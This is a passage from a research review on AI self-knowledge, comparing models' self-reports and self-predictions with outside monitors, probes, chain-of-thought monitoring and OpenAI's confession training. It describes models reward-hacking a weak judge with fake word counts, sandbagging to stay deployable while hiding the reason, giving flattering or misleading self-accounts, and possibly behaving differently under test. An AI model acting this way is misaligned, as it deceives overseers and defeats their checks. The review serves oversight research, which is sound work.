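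The τ² policy figures are weak evidence that each model breaks the airline's rules in its own way. The cross-model mean scored −0.09, but the test set contained only seven situations, and with seven unrelated pairs of figures, a correlation anywhere between about −0.75 and 0.75 is unremarkable. On the situations used for tuning, the cross-model mean had scored 0.32. The 97% isn't separate evidence, because it is calculated from the same weak correlation. Even where the estimate is sound, it is an upper limit on what a model could report, since some quirks may be stable but inaccessible to the model.

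In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 forecast how training a model towards one tendency would affect its other tendencies. Its best forecasts had correlations of about 0.35 with the measured effects, and the effects already measured in other models were again a better guide. Claude gave one set of forecasts for all the models, so this study also tested its general knowledge about AI systems.

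### What a cross-model mean cannot detect

The cross-model mean can't reveal anything peculiar to the target model, because it uses no information about that model. Suppose most models give in more often in law than in chemistry, but one model does the opposite because of unusual training. The cross-model mean will rank the two subjects in the wrong order for that model, and the developer won't be able to tell from the forecast. The mean would also miss a hidden trigger that exists in only one model.

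Forecasting each model's rate from the average of the others is also useless for deciding which model misbehaves most. Suppose three models misbehave 10%, 20% and 60% of the time. Their forecasts would be 40%, 35% and 15%, the exact reverse of the true order. This happens with any set of rates, because leaving out a higher rate lowers the average of the rest. Blandfort and Pawar avoid the problem because they score rankings of situations within one model.

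One outside method in the study does observe the target. A separate model wrote new scenarios from a short description of the situation, the target acted them out, and a third model judged the target's behavior. This was the most expensive method in the study, and its average correlation was only 0.14. On agentic misalignment, though, its correlation was 0.56, the highest of any method, compared with 0.30 for the cross-model mean.

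The scenario writer did worse, at 0.27, when given the original test material. The new scenarios copied the look of the originals, such as an inbox full of emails, but seldom recreated the pressure that led to the harmful choice. When working from the short description, the writer had gone straight to the decision. Staged tests can therefore reveal what is particular to a model, if they include whatever provokes the behaviour.

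### What self-reports still added

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether self-reports add information beyond the cross-model mean by measuring how closely the reports tracked the part of a model's behaviour that the mean had missed. This partial correlation was 0.04 (interval −0.06 to 0.14) for self-reports based on a description and 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20) for self-predictions based on the exact questions. The gain was clearest on sycophancy (0.21) and DiscrimEval (0.15).

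So a model that has seen the exact questions can add useful information, though that information isn't necessarily self-knowledge. For instance, the model may have noticed that a question was confusing in a way that the other models' average rates didn't reflect. A weighted combination of the two forecasts did about as well as the cross-model mean alone, which suggests the extra information is hard to use.

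### Training a model on its own record

If models lack information about their tendencies, developers could try to train it into them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models to predict their own acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". They chose this measure because it varies far more between models than the plain rate of agreement, so a model can't predict it well from general knowledge.

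All four models became much better at predicting their own gap on topics left out of training. But the training also changed how they answered the underlying questions, so the next table shows two scores for each trained model's predictions, one against its behaviour after training and one against its behaviour before.

| Model | Self-prediction before training | After training, scored on new behaviour | After training, scored on old behaviour | Change in behaviour (points) |
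|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 |

Training a model to predict its own behaviour can change that behaviour, and Qwen is the clearest example. Its predictions matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, so a developer who checked them against the original measurements would overestimate how accurately the current model predicts itself. Retraining on new measurements could change the behaviour again. Repeating the process works only if the behaviour stops changing, and Gemma's had nearly stopped after one round.

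Blandfort and Pawar also say that Llama partly describes how it used to behave. The table doesn't support this well, because Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour much better than its old behaviour. Predictions and behaviour depend on the same weights, so training may have brought them closer together. In either case, a developer has to measure the model again after training it.

Training can also make a model's self-reports look better by making the model behave more like other models. On DiscrimEval, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.22 after training. The correlation for the cross-model mean, which uses no input from Llama, rose by 0.13 because Llama had become more typical. Only the remaining 0.09 could reflect better self-knowledge. For Gemma, the remainder was 0.29, but the models showed no consistent gain on sycophancy or exam accuracy.

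### Why a rate may be harder to report than a single answer

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single computation contains a rate. If they are right, this would explain why training a model to predict its next response barely helped it report its rates, and why training on rates had such narrow effects.

Training can lead a model to memorize a number for one type of question, such as "83% for questions like these", but that number is of little use for a different type. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis because they didn't examine the models' activations.

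One result does not fit this explanation well. A model that sees the exact questions could in principle predict its response to each one and average the predictions, without needing a stored rate. Yet after Llama had learned to predict features of its next response much more accurately, its correlation on this task rose only from 0.45 to 0.50. The skill may not extend from predicting, say, the second word of a reply to predicting whether the model will give in to an objection. Or the model may have the skill but not apply it unless told to.

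An experimenter could separate these possibilities by making the model write out its answer before forecasting. The experimenter could also show the model all the questions at once, ask for the overall rate, and compare that estimate with the average of its separate predictions. If models have difficulty combining many cases, the single estimate should be less accurate, even though the information is identical.

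Weak evidence suggests that models draw on their own processing when they read a question. When asked to predict how other, named models would do on specific exam questions and PropensityBench cases, they gave answers that fit their own results slightly better than those of the models they were asked about (0.28 against 0.21 on the exam questions). If so, a model has some inside information about individual questions, but it applies that information to other models as well as to itself. Cross-prediction tests measure whether a model can use such information to predict its own behavior better than a well-informed outsider can.

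### When 0% is the right answer

Correlation can't measure the accuracy of a model that truthfully reports that it never misbehaves. In nine of the 15 combinations that Blandfort and Pawar dropped, the model showed none of the behaviour in any test situation. GPT-5.5, with or without reasoning, never used a forbidden tool on PropensityBench, and neither did Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning. Their flat denials were correct as far as the test could show. But models that did use forbidden tools made the same denial, so a developer couldn't tell from the denial alone whether it was true.

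A model may also have a clean record because it recognised the test (evaluation awareness) and behaved differently. The forbidden tools in these scenarios are conspicuous. If they revealed the test to some models, the measured rate of misbehaviour is too low, and denials that look accurate could be wrong about behaviour in ordinary use. The study has no way to detect this.

The results also depend on the choice of models. A cross-model mean works better when the other models resemble the target, and any estimate of what is specific to one model depends on the models used for comparison. No model was run above a low reasoning setting. The evaluations are public, so models may have seen them in training, which should have made self-prediction easier. Even the list experiment can't fully distinguish a model that doesn't know its tendencies from one that consistently misreports them.

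### An independent comparison

The closest thing to a replication is *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which uses everyday tasks and studies much milder behaviour. It recorded how models carried out 86 tasks, such as planning a trip, with search and programming tools and a simulated user. A language model that wasn't told which model had produced each record then classified 23 habits, such as whether the model asked questions before answering. When at least two of three human raters agreed, its classification matched theirs 84% of the time.

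Fourteen of the models also answered multiple-choice questions about these habits. Their answers matched their own most common behaviour 50.9% of the time and other models' most common behaviour 48.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random choices. So the self-reports contained information, but nearly all of it applied equally well to other models. This result is very close to Blandfort and Pawar's, although Song and colleagues did not ask a generic-agent question.

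The average hides some large differences between models. Claude Opus 5 correctly described its own most common behaviour on 13 of the 23 habits, while the same answers fit the other models on about seven. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 also described themselves better than they described others, by 18 and 10 percentage points. But GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage was only 4 points, and six of the 14 models described others better than themselves. With 23 habits per model, some gaps will arise by chance, but Claude Opus 5's is large enough to be worth testing on new tasks.

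The models often gave flattering answers here as well. They chose "names its own mistake" in 96% of answers about how they correct errors, but they named their mistakes in only 23% of the cases where the question arose. Other answers were too harsh. In 68% of answers, models said they applied a user's requirements inconsistently from one version of their work to the next, but they did this 27% of the time.

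## Cross-prediction experiments: does a model have inside information about itself?

Models that forecast their own rates of behaviour did no better than equally informed outsiders. They might still have privileged access to something more specific, such as the answer they are about to give to one question, and cross-prediction experiments can test for this.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced the test. With Llama 3.1 70B as the target and GPT-4o as the outsider, it works like this:

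1. Llama answers thousands of short prompts, such as an unfinished sentence from Wikipedia. The researchers record one property of each answer, such as its second character.
2. They fine-tune Llama to predict that property when a question presents the prompt as a hypothetical.
3. They fine-tune GPT-4o on the same questions, with the properties of Llama's answers as the correct responses.
4. Both models predict Llama's answers to prompts from new datasets.

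The questions ask for a property of the answer because a model asked for its whole answer could ignore the hypothetical and just respond to the prompt. Neither model can write out reasoning first. Step 2 slightly changes how Llama behaves, so GPT-4o learns from the trained version of Llama, which is also the version both models must predict. If anything, this should favour GPT-4o.

Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were swapped, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's greater capability can't explain both results. More data didn't close the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The much weaker GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points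 better than another model did.

Training was essential. Before it, the models predicted themselves about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer.

Two further results suggest that the trained models used more than the answers they were trained on. The first is that training improved their estimates of probabilities that the training data did not include. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time, but the training data contained only the most likely character, not its probability. On one animal-naming task, training a model on its own answers cut the average error in such probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7, while training it on another model's answers cut the error only to 21.3. The effect was weaker for Llama on other properties.

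Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. In contrast, when Blandfort and Pawar trained Qwen2.5-72B to report a rate, its reports matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

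Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates itself. When asked for the second character of its answer to "Near the summits of Mount", it would first compute "Fuji" and then pick out the "u" before producing any text. They did not look inside the models to test this.

This would also explain why the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. A model can't compute a whole story before producing its first word. Training on short answers also didn't clearly improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge, including one in which a model has to coordinate with copies of itself.

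The advantage also disappeared for a form of sycophancy. Binder and colleagues trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would switch its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, both well above the 50% baseline.

### Resemblance as a rival explanation

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and no other model is as similar to Llama as Llama itself. If a model predicts behavior partly from its own habits, it will be more accurate about models that resemble it and most accurate about itself, even without special access to itself.

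Suppose a model correctly predicts 30% of the answers of a rival that it agrees with half the time, and 46% of the answers of a sibling that it agrees with 90% of the time. If accuracy keeps rising with agreement at that rate, the model should predict 50% of its own answers, since it agrees with itself completely. A self-prediction score of 60% would therefore suggest that it has inside information about itself, because resemblance alone would explain only 50%.

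Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran this kind of test on 21 open models, including near-copies that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. They used pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured a model's actual preference as log *P*(first sentence) − log *P*(second sentence), where *P* is the probability the model assigns to that sentence. They measured its stated preference by asking it questions such as which sentence is better English.

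The first experiment correlated one model's stated preferences with the other's actual preferences for every pair of models, using the 294 sentence pairs on which the models differed at least a little. Stated preferences matched the actual preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. A model's statements matched its own preferences significantly better than those of unrelated models, but not significantly better than those of a near-copy or another member of its family. A second experiment, on which word should come next, also found that models had no advantage in reporting their own preferences.

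This shows that an unrelated outsider is a weak comparison, and none of the outsiders in *Looking Inward* was a near-copy of its target. But the finding doesn't overturn the results of Binder and colleagues, because the 21 models weren't trained to predict themselves.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Averaged over four tasks, untrained models predicted themselves better than their peers predicted them (p = 0.021). In one task, a model writes ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess the word. The copy has the same associations as the writer, so it should do well even if the writer knows nothing about itself. A comparison with the average of other models can't separate the effect of these shared associations from privileged access.

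Controlling for resemblance can also hide a model's use of internal information. A model that predicts its own answers by simulating them will be nearly as accurate about a near-copy that would answer the same way, and vice versa. So if a near-copy predicts the model as well as the model predicts itself, the model may still be using its own processing, but the developer could use the near-copy as a monitor and lose no accuracy.

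### Tests in which the target had no advantage

In the temperature experiments by Song and colleagues, models did not beat chance when judging either themselves or other models. This was a hard test of privileged access because temperature isn't part of the model's own computation. Software applies it afterwards, when it picks each word from the probabilities the model has produced. The model could detect a high temperature only from its text, for instance if the text contained words it had given a low probability.

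*Would this change your answer?* tested behaviour closer to everyday use. An automated investigator searched models' replies to real user prompts for anything unexpected, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers a short program could return in 26 of 30 replies. After the investigator renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

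Each test item is a statement that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. The statement is true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was at most 15 points. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on 23,944 statements about themselves, and separate copies were trained on the same number about the other model. On roughly 1,400 to 1,500 new statements per target, neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. All four trained versions roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model that saw only the transcript and the statement.

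Access to the target's activations didn't help an outsider either. When Opus judged statements about Gemma from the transcript alone, it rated a true statement above a false one with probability 0.814. With tools that describe activations in words or as labelled features, the probability was between 0.808 and 0.812. One tool's descriptions included both the edited detail and the behaviour in most cases, but explicitly linked them for only 0.6% of the true statements. The link may be missing from the activations, or current tools may be unable to express it.

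In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were correct. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since Qwen gets 83.5% of the questions right and Llama 78.3%. A monitor that knows the subject can therefore judge whether an answer is correct without knowing anything about the model that wrote it.

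They then hid the answers, so that knowing the subject would help less. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. This tie is weaker evidence against a self-advantage than it looks, because Llama is right about 78% of the time, and a predictor that always guessed "correct" would do about as well as either model. If neither model had learned much, the comparison could easily miss a small self-advantage.

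Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models and compared it with eight copies that were each trained on one model's record. The copy trained on all eight records was more accurate for every model, by an average of 2.2 points. It was also 2.4 points more accurate about Llama3-70B's answers than Llama3-70B's own confidence was, despite being a much smaller model.

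### How agreement hides inside information

Ties on exam questions could also arise because the two models tend to get the same questions right. Suppose they are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions. If the outside model could predict its own results perfectly, it could use those predictions for the target and be correct 80 times, without any information about the target. The target might tie with it if it had equally good information about itself but used it imperfectly.

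In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that models agree on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each target model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. One probe used the target's own activations as it read the question, and the others used the activations of other models reading the same question.

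Across all questions, the target's own activations gave little or no advantage. Ashuach and colleagues also scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, the probe with access to the target's activations led by about 5% on factual recall, and was ahead in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but it had no lead on mathematics. The factual advantage grew through the later layers, which fits the idea that it reflects whether the model has retrieved a particular fact from memory.

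The 5% probably overstates what the target's own signal adds. In the invented example, an outsider that relied on its own results would get all 20 of the disputed questions wrong. Part of the gap could therefore come from the outsider's signal misleading it about the target, with less coming from the target's own signal. Even then, the outsider would need a signal about its own success that doesn't apply to the target, which is also inside information. The result is good evidence that such information exists, but not good evidence of how much a developer would gain from it.

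It also concerns activations rather than self-reports, and a model may be unable to put the same signal into words.

### Explanations that help an observer

If a model has inside information it can express, its explanations should help people or other models predict what it will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For example, a target model reads a patient's profile, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, receives the profile and the decision and predicts what the target will decide about another patient who differs in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

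Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the predictor's possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, which gives a score of 34.7%. A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean the explanations made predictions worse. Across 18 models, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%.

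This doesn't yet show privileged access, since any sensible explanation might help. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model that had reached the same decision but belonged to a different family.

| Target's family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
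| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

The targets' own explanations improved predictions more than another model's did in every family, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. But another model's explanation still gave roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Part of that seems to come from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too often that a small change in the case would change the decision. The predictor gpt-oss-20b made this mistake 35% of the time without explanations and 18% with them.

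The small remaining advantage could come from privileged access. Most of the target models reasoned before answering and may have drawn on that text, but the Gemma models showed an advantage without doing so. Resemblance between models is harder to rule out as the cause, because the replacement explanations always came from another model family, and a close relative of the target might have explained its decisions equally well.

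Some explanations misled the predictors. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the target model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

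Moral dilemmas of this kind produced the lowest average gain, 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on moral dilemmas was −30%. This resembles the human pattern of poor self-knowledge on evaluative traits, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute the low gain to the evaluative nature of moral dilemmas.

The choice of monitor mattered as much as the explanation. Gemini 3 Flash predicted the targets correctly 79.4% of the time without explanations, while Qwen3-32B was correct 76.9% of the time with them. Explanations still helped Gemini, but by about 5 points instead of 12.

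### Models that describe their own activations

The largest self-advantages come from training models to report what happens inside them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to describe what kind of text individual activation patterns in Llama-3.1-8B respond to. For a pattern that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names".

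The first score in the table measures how well the descriptions of new patterns matched reference descriptions, out of 100. The second measures how well descriptions of complete activations, which training did not include, predicted where those activations would be strong.

| Model giving the description | New patterns | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
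| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a prepared translation | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without one | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The target beat a model almost nine times its size, so greater ability doesn't make up for being an outsider. But closely related models did about as well as the target. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same series, practically tied with it on both measures.

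This is partly because Li and colleagues fed the activations directly into the describing model as if they were a word. A related model encodes information in much the same way and can use them immediately, but a model of a different size needs a translation step. When the researchers prepared that step in advance, the 70B model's score on complete activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. Much of the target's advantage therefore comes from sharing a format with the activations, which a related model also does.

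Li and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B exam questions that contained a hint such as "Hint: A", and trained both Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time, up from 8.9% before training, compared with 58.1% for Llama. In a third task, the models predicted how Qwen's output would change when the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a different sentence, and Qwen again did better (64.0% against 54.1%). These two tasks compared Qwen with only one other model, from a different family, so it is unclear how well another Qwen model would have done.

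### Do simple features of the input explain the results?

Singh and colleagues argue that some apparent introspection needs no inside information, because a simple classifier can get the same answers from the input. They re-examined an experiment in which researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, gave the model some examples and asked it to sort new sentences. A classifier given only the words' initial encodings, before the network had processed them in context, did at least as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues used groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the larger group.

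They found the same for a test of whether models can tell how strongly they hold conflicting beliefs, as when a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris but the prompt gives it as Rome. Llama 3 70B had identified the strength of its original belief with 46% accuracy. A classifier given only the encodings of "France" and "Rome" reached 50%.

A third experiment needs a different explanation. Researchers had added a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected "thought". Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, often said yes, and rarely did so when nothing had been changed. But they also reported injected thoughts when Singh and colleagues left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. The models may have detected something unusual without being able to tell whether it came from the prompt or from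 a change to their activations.

These controls show that the models could have succeeded without privileged access, but they don't rule out that the models had it. If simple features of the input were enough to predict a model's answers, an outsider trained on the same questions and answers should predict them as well as the model does. That fits the ties on sycophancy and prompt edits, but not the 17-point gap between Llama and GPT-4o or the advantage on disputed factual questions.

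Singh and colleagues accept that the experiment by Binder and colleagues meets their condition for privileged access, but object that a model simulating its own answer is only doing what it normally does with a prompt. Introspection in their stronger sense would require the model to represent its own internal states as such. They point out that a model also uses its internal states to judge the sentiment of a text, which nobody calls introspection.

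This dispute matters for oversight mainly because it affects what else a model might be able to report about itself. A developer can use an accurate prediction however the model arrived at it. But a model that can only simulate its next answer can't report a goal or habit that the answer doesn't reveal.

### Where the target has an edge

The self-advantages are easier to understand alongside what each prediction requires.

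| What the model predicts or describes | Target's advantage over outsiders | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| A property of its own short answer | 13 to 17 points, in the two main comparisons | One word or a few characters |
| Its exam answer without a hint | 25 points | One letter |
| The meaning of its own activations | Large over unrelated models, none over the closest relative | A pattern already in its own format |
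| Whether it will recall a fact (read by a probe) | About 5%, where models disagree | Whether it has retrieved the fact |
| Whether it will solve a mathematics problem (read by a probe) | None | The result of steps it hasn't taken yet |
| Whether it will give in to "Are you sure?" | None | An answer, then a reaction to a challenge |
| Whether editing a prompt will change its reply | None | Two rates over many long replies |

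In the first four rows, the model can compute what it needs while reading the question, and the result differs from one model to another. In the last three, the behaviour depends on text the model hasn't yet produced. This pattern could explain why Li and colleagues found a self-advantage while *Would this change your answer?* did not, although both used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues' hint task depended on a single letter, while *Would this change your answer?* covered whole replies. The latter paper proposes other explanations: self-advantages may be fragile, or may appear for varied behaviour only after more training. Nobody has yet settled this by keeping the behaviour the same and varying only the length of the reply.

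Having access to information about itself doesn't always enable a model to report it. A model computes a sentence's probability while reading it, but the untrained models in the grammar study described their own preferences no better than they described those of near-copies.

Most of these advantages have little practical use, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge about their own tasks. A developer who wants to know the second character of a model's answer can just run the model. Factual recall is different, because running the model produces an answer without showing whether it is true. If a model could learn to report the signal that the probes found, the developer would learn something that neither the answer nor another model's record contains.

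## Training studies: teaching models to report on themselves

Without training in self-report, models rarely describe themselves better than an outsider can, even when probes find relevant information in their activations. Training might change that by rewarding a model for admitting what it did, or by teaching it to put into words what it has learned. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on behavioural records, but this had narrow effects and changed some of the behaviour the models were being taught to predict. Other groups have since tried different methods.

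### A second answer rewarded only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, to produce "confessions". After the model answers a user, it receives a further instruction to report on that answer. It lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything that was unclear.

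A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and the score never affects the reward for the main answer. If a model cheats on a programming task and then admits it, it keeps any reward from cheating and gets a further reward for the admission. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI added this step to 25% of the training. Developers don't have to label the answers as good or bad beforehand, so they could use confessions across ordinary training tasks as well as in special tests of honesty.

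A model might learn to fool the confession judge just as it learns to fool the judge of its answers. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that admitting is usually easier than lying. In their example, a real solution to a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance, so the model gets more reward on average by cheating. Once it has cheated, though, it can prove this by pointing to the trick. Even if a denial would fool the confession judge half the time, an honest confession gets more reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. It is also easier for the judge to check one admitted fault than to search an answer for every possible fault.

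To test this, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. One prompt asked for a letter with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these failures in the answers. But the confessions improved under the same judge, and by the end the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

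This strongly supports the argument when a fault is easy to demonstrate. Anyone can check a word count once the model has pointed to the sentence. A subtle bias in a recommendation would be much harder for the model to prove or for the judge to confirm.

### How often the confessions were right

OpenAI also tested the model on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it doesn't show how much of the misbehaviour went unconfessed. A figure of 4.4% would mean that the model failed to confess a tenth of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in 44% of cases, but half if it misbehaved in 8.8%.

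*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of the 12 evaluations. The next table combines the five evaluations of hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

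The four figures add up to only 95.3%, so rates derived from them are approximate. They imply that the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but that about one confession in five was false. That rate of false confessions may be acceptable if a confession only sends the answer to a person for checking, but it would be a problem if software automatically blocked every answer that came with a confession.

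Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to name the instruction it had broken, while the untrained model more often said it was unsure whether it had done anything wrong. The untrained model may therefore have already had some of the necessary information but hedged instead of using it.

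OpenAI attributes almost all of the remaining misses to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This fits the argument that admitting is easy, since a model can only admit what it has noticed. Such confusion also limits what rewards for honesty can achieve, because a model that misunderstood the task while answering may misunderstand it again while confessing. An outside monitor that knows the task better could catch those cases.

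One result is harder to attribute to confusion. In a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After confession training, it did worse at confessing on this test. It often admitted giving wrong answers but left out that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these cases as borderline. But the reason for the wrong answers distinguishes sandbagging from failing a hard exam, and a developer can't infer that reason from a list of them. A better check is to remove the warning about deployment and see whether the score rises.

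### Confessions compared with written reasoning

A developer who wants to know whether a model misbehaved can also have a monitor read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of such monitors. In some, researchers add a hint or a source of bias to the prompt and test whether the monitor can tell if it influenced the model's answer. Others test whether the monitor can identify the steps a model took to solve a problem, or detect whether it cheated. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors given only actions and answers.

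In January 2026, Barak and colleagues gave a monitor a model's confessions, either with the model's reasoning or in place of it. Confessions improved detection on some datasets, but on many the monitor did worse with confessions than with reasoning. The comparison was preliminary, and many of the datasets were poorly suited to confessions. For example, a hint can change a model's answer without causing it to break any instruction, so a confession that lists broken instructions need not mention the hint.

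This is also a limit on confessions in general, because a confession answers a fixed set of questions. A model's reasoning can reveal something nobody thought to ask about, since the model writes it to solve the task.

Models without confession training reveal less in their answers than in their reasoning. OpenAI asked several of them follow-up questions, such as whether they had done "something sketchy". Monitors benefited more from reading the reasoning behind the follow-up answer than from the answer alone. Confession training is meant to put the same information in the answer. It also works when a model answers without written reasoning, which would matter if future models stopped reasoning in readable text.

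Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, found that trained self-reports caught more covert misbehaviour than an outside monitor of similar ability in one set of tests.

It isn't clear whether confessions draw on privileged access. While confessing, a model can still use the activations from its original answer, which an outside reader of the transcript doesn't have. Barak and colleagues haven't yet tested whether this helps, but they suggest doing so by having the model confess about transcripts that a different model produced. If it did equally well on those, the training would mainly have taught it to read transcripts well, and a developer could use a separate model instead.

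Developers could also undermine confessions by using them to punish misbehaviour. ML Safety Newsletter points out that this would favour well-behaved models, but also models that misbehave and hide it.

### Tendencies that researchers plant

A confession describes one answer. To study reports of lasting tendencies, researchers can plant a tendency through fine-tuning, so that they know what a correct report would contain. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to choose the riskier of two options in many invented scenarios, without ever labelling those options as risky. When they asked the models about themselves, some described themselves as risk-seeking, though nobody had trained them to do so. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes this study and partly repeats it.

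Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, ran three of the original tests on open models. One uses a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word without saying it first. They asked the models direct questions, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The table shows how often the answers matched the planted tendency after fine-tuning a single layer and after fine-tuning all layers.

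| Planted tendency | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risky gambles | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 56% | 68% |

Wang and colleagues offer a simple explanation for results like these. In Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuning on risky or safe choices had nearly the same effect as adding one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. In a model trained to be cautious, the vector was associated with words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Adding a vector like this directly, without the usual fine-tuning, also made the model describe itself correctly. The same push towards the concept of risk makes a model gamble and answer "risk" when someone asks whether it prefers risk or safety, so the model doesn't need to observe its own choices.

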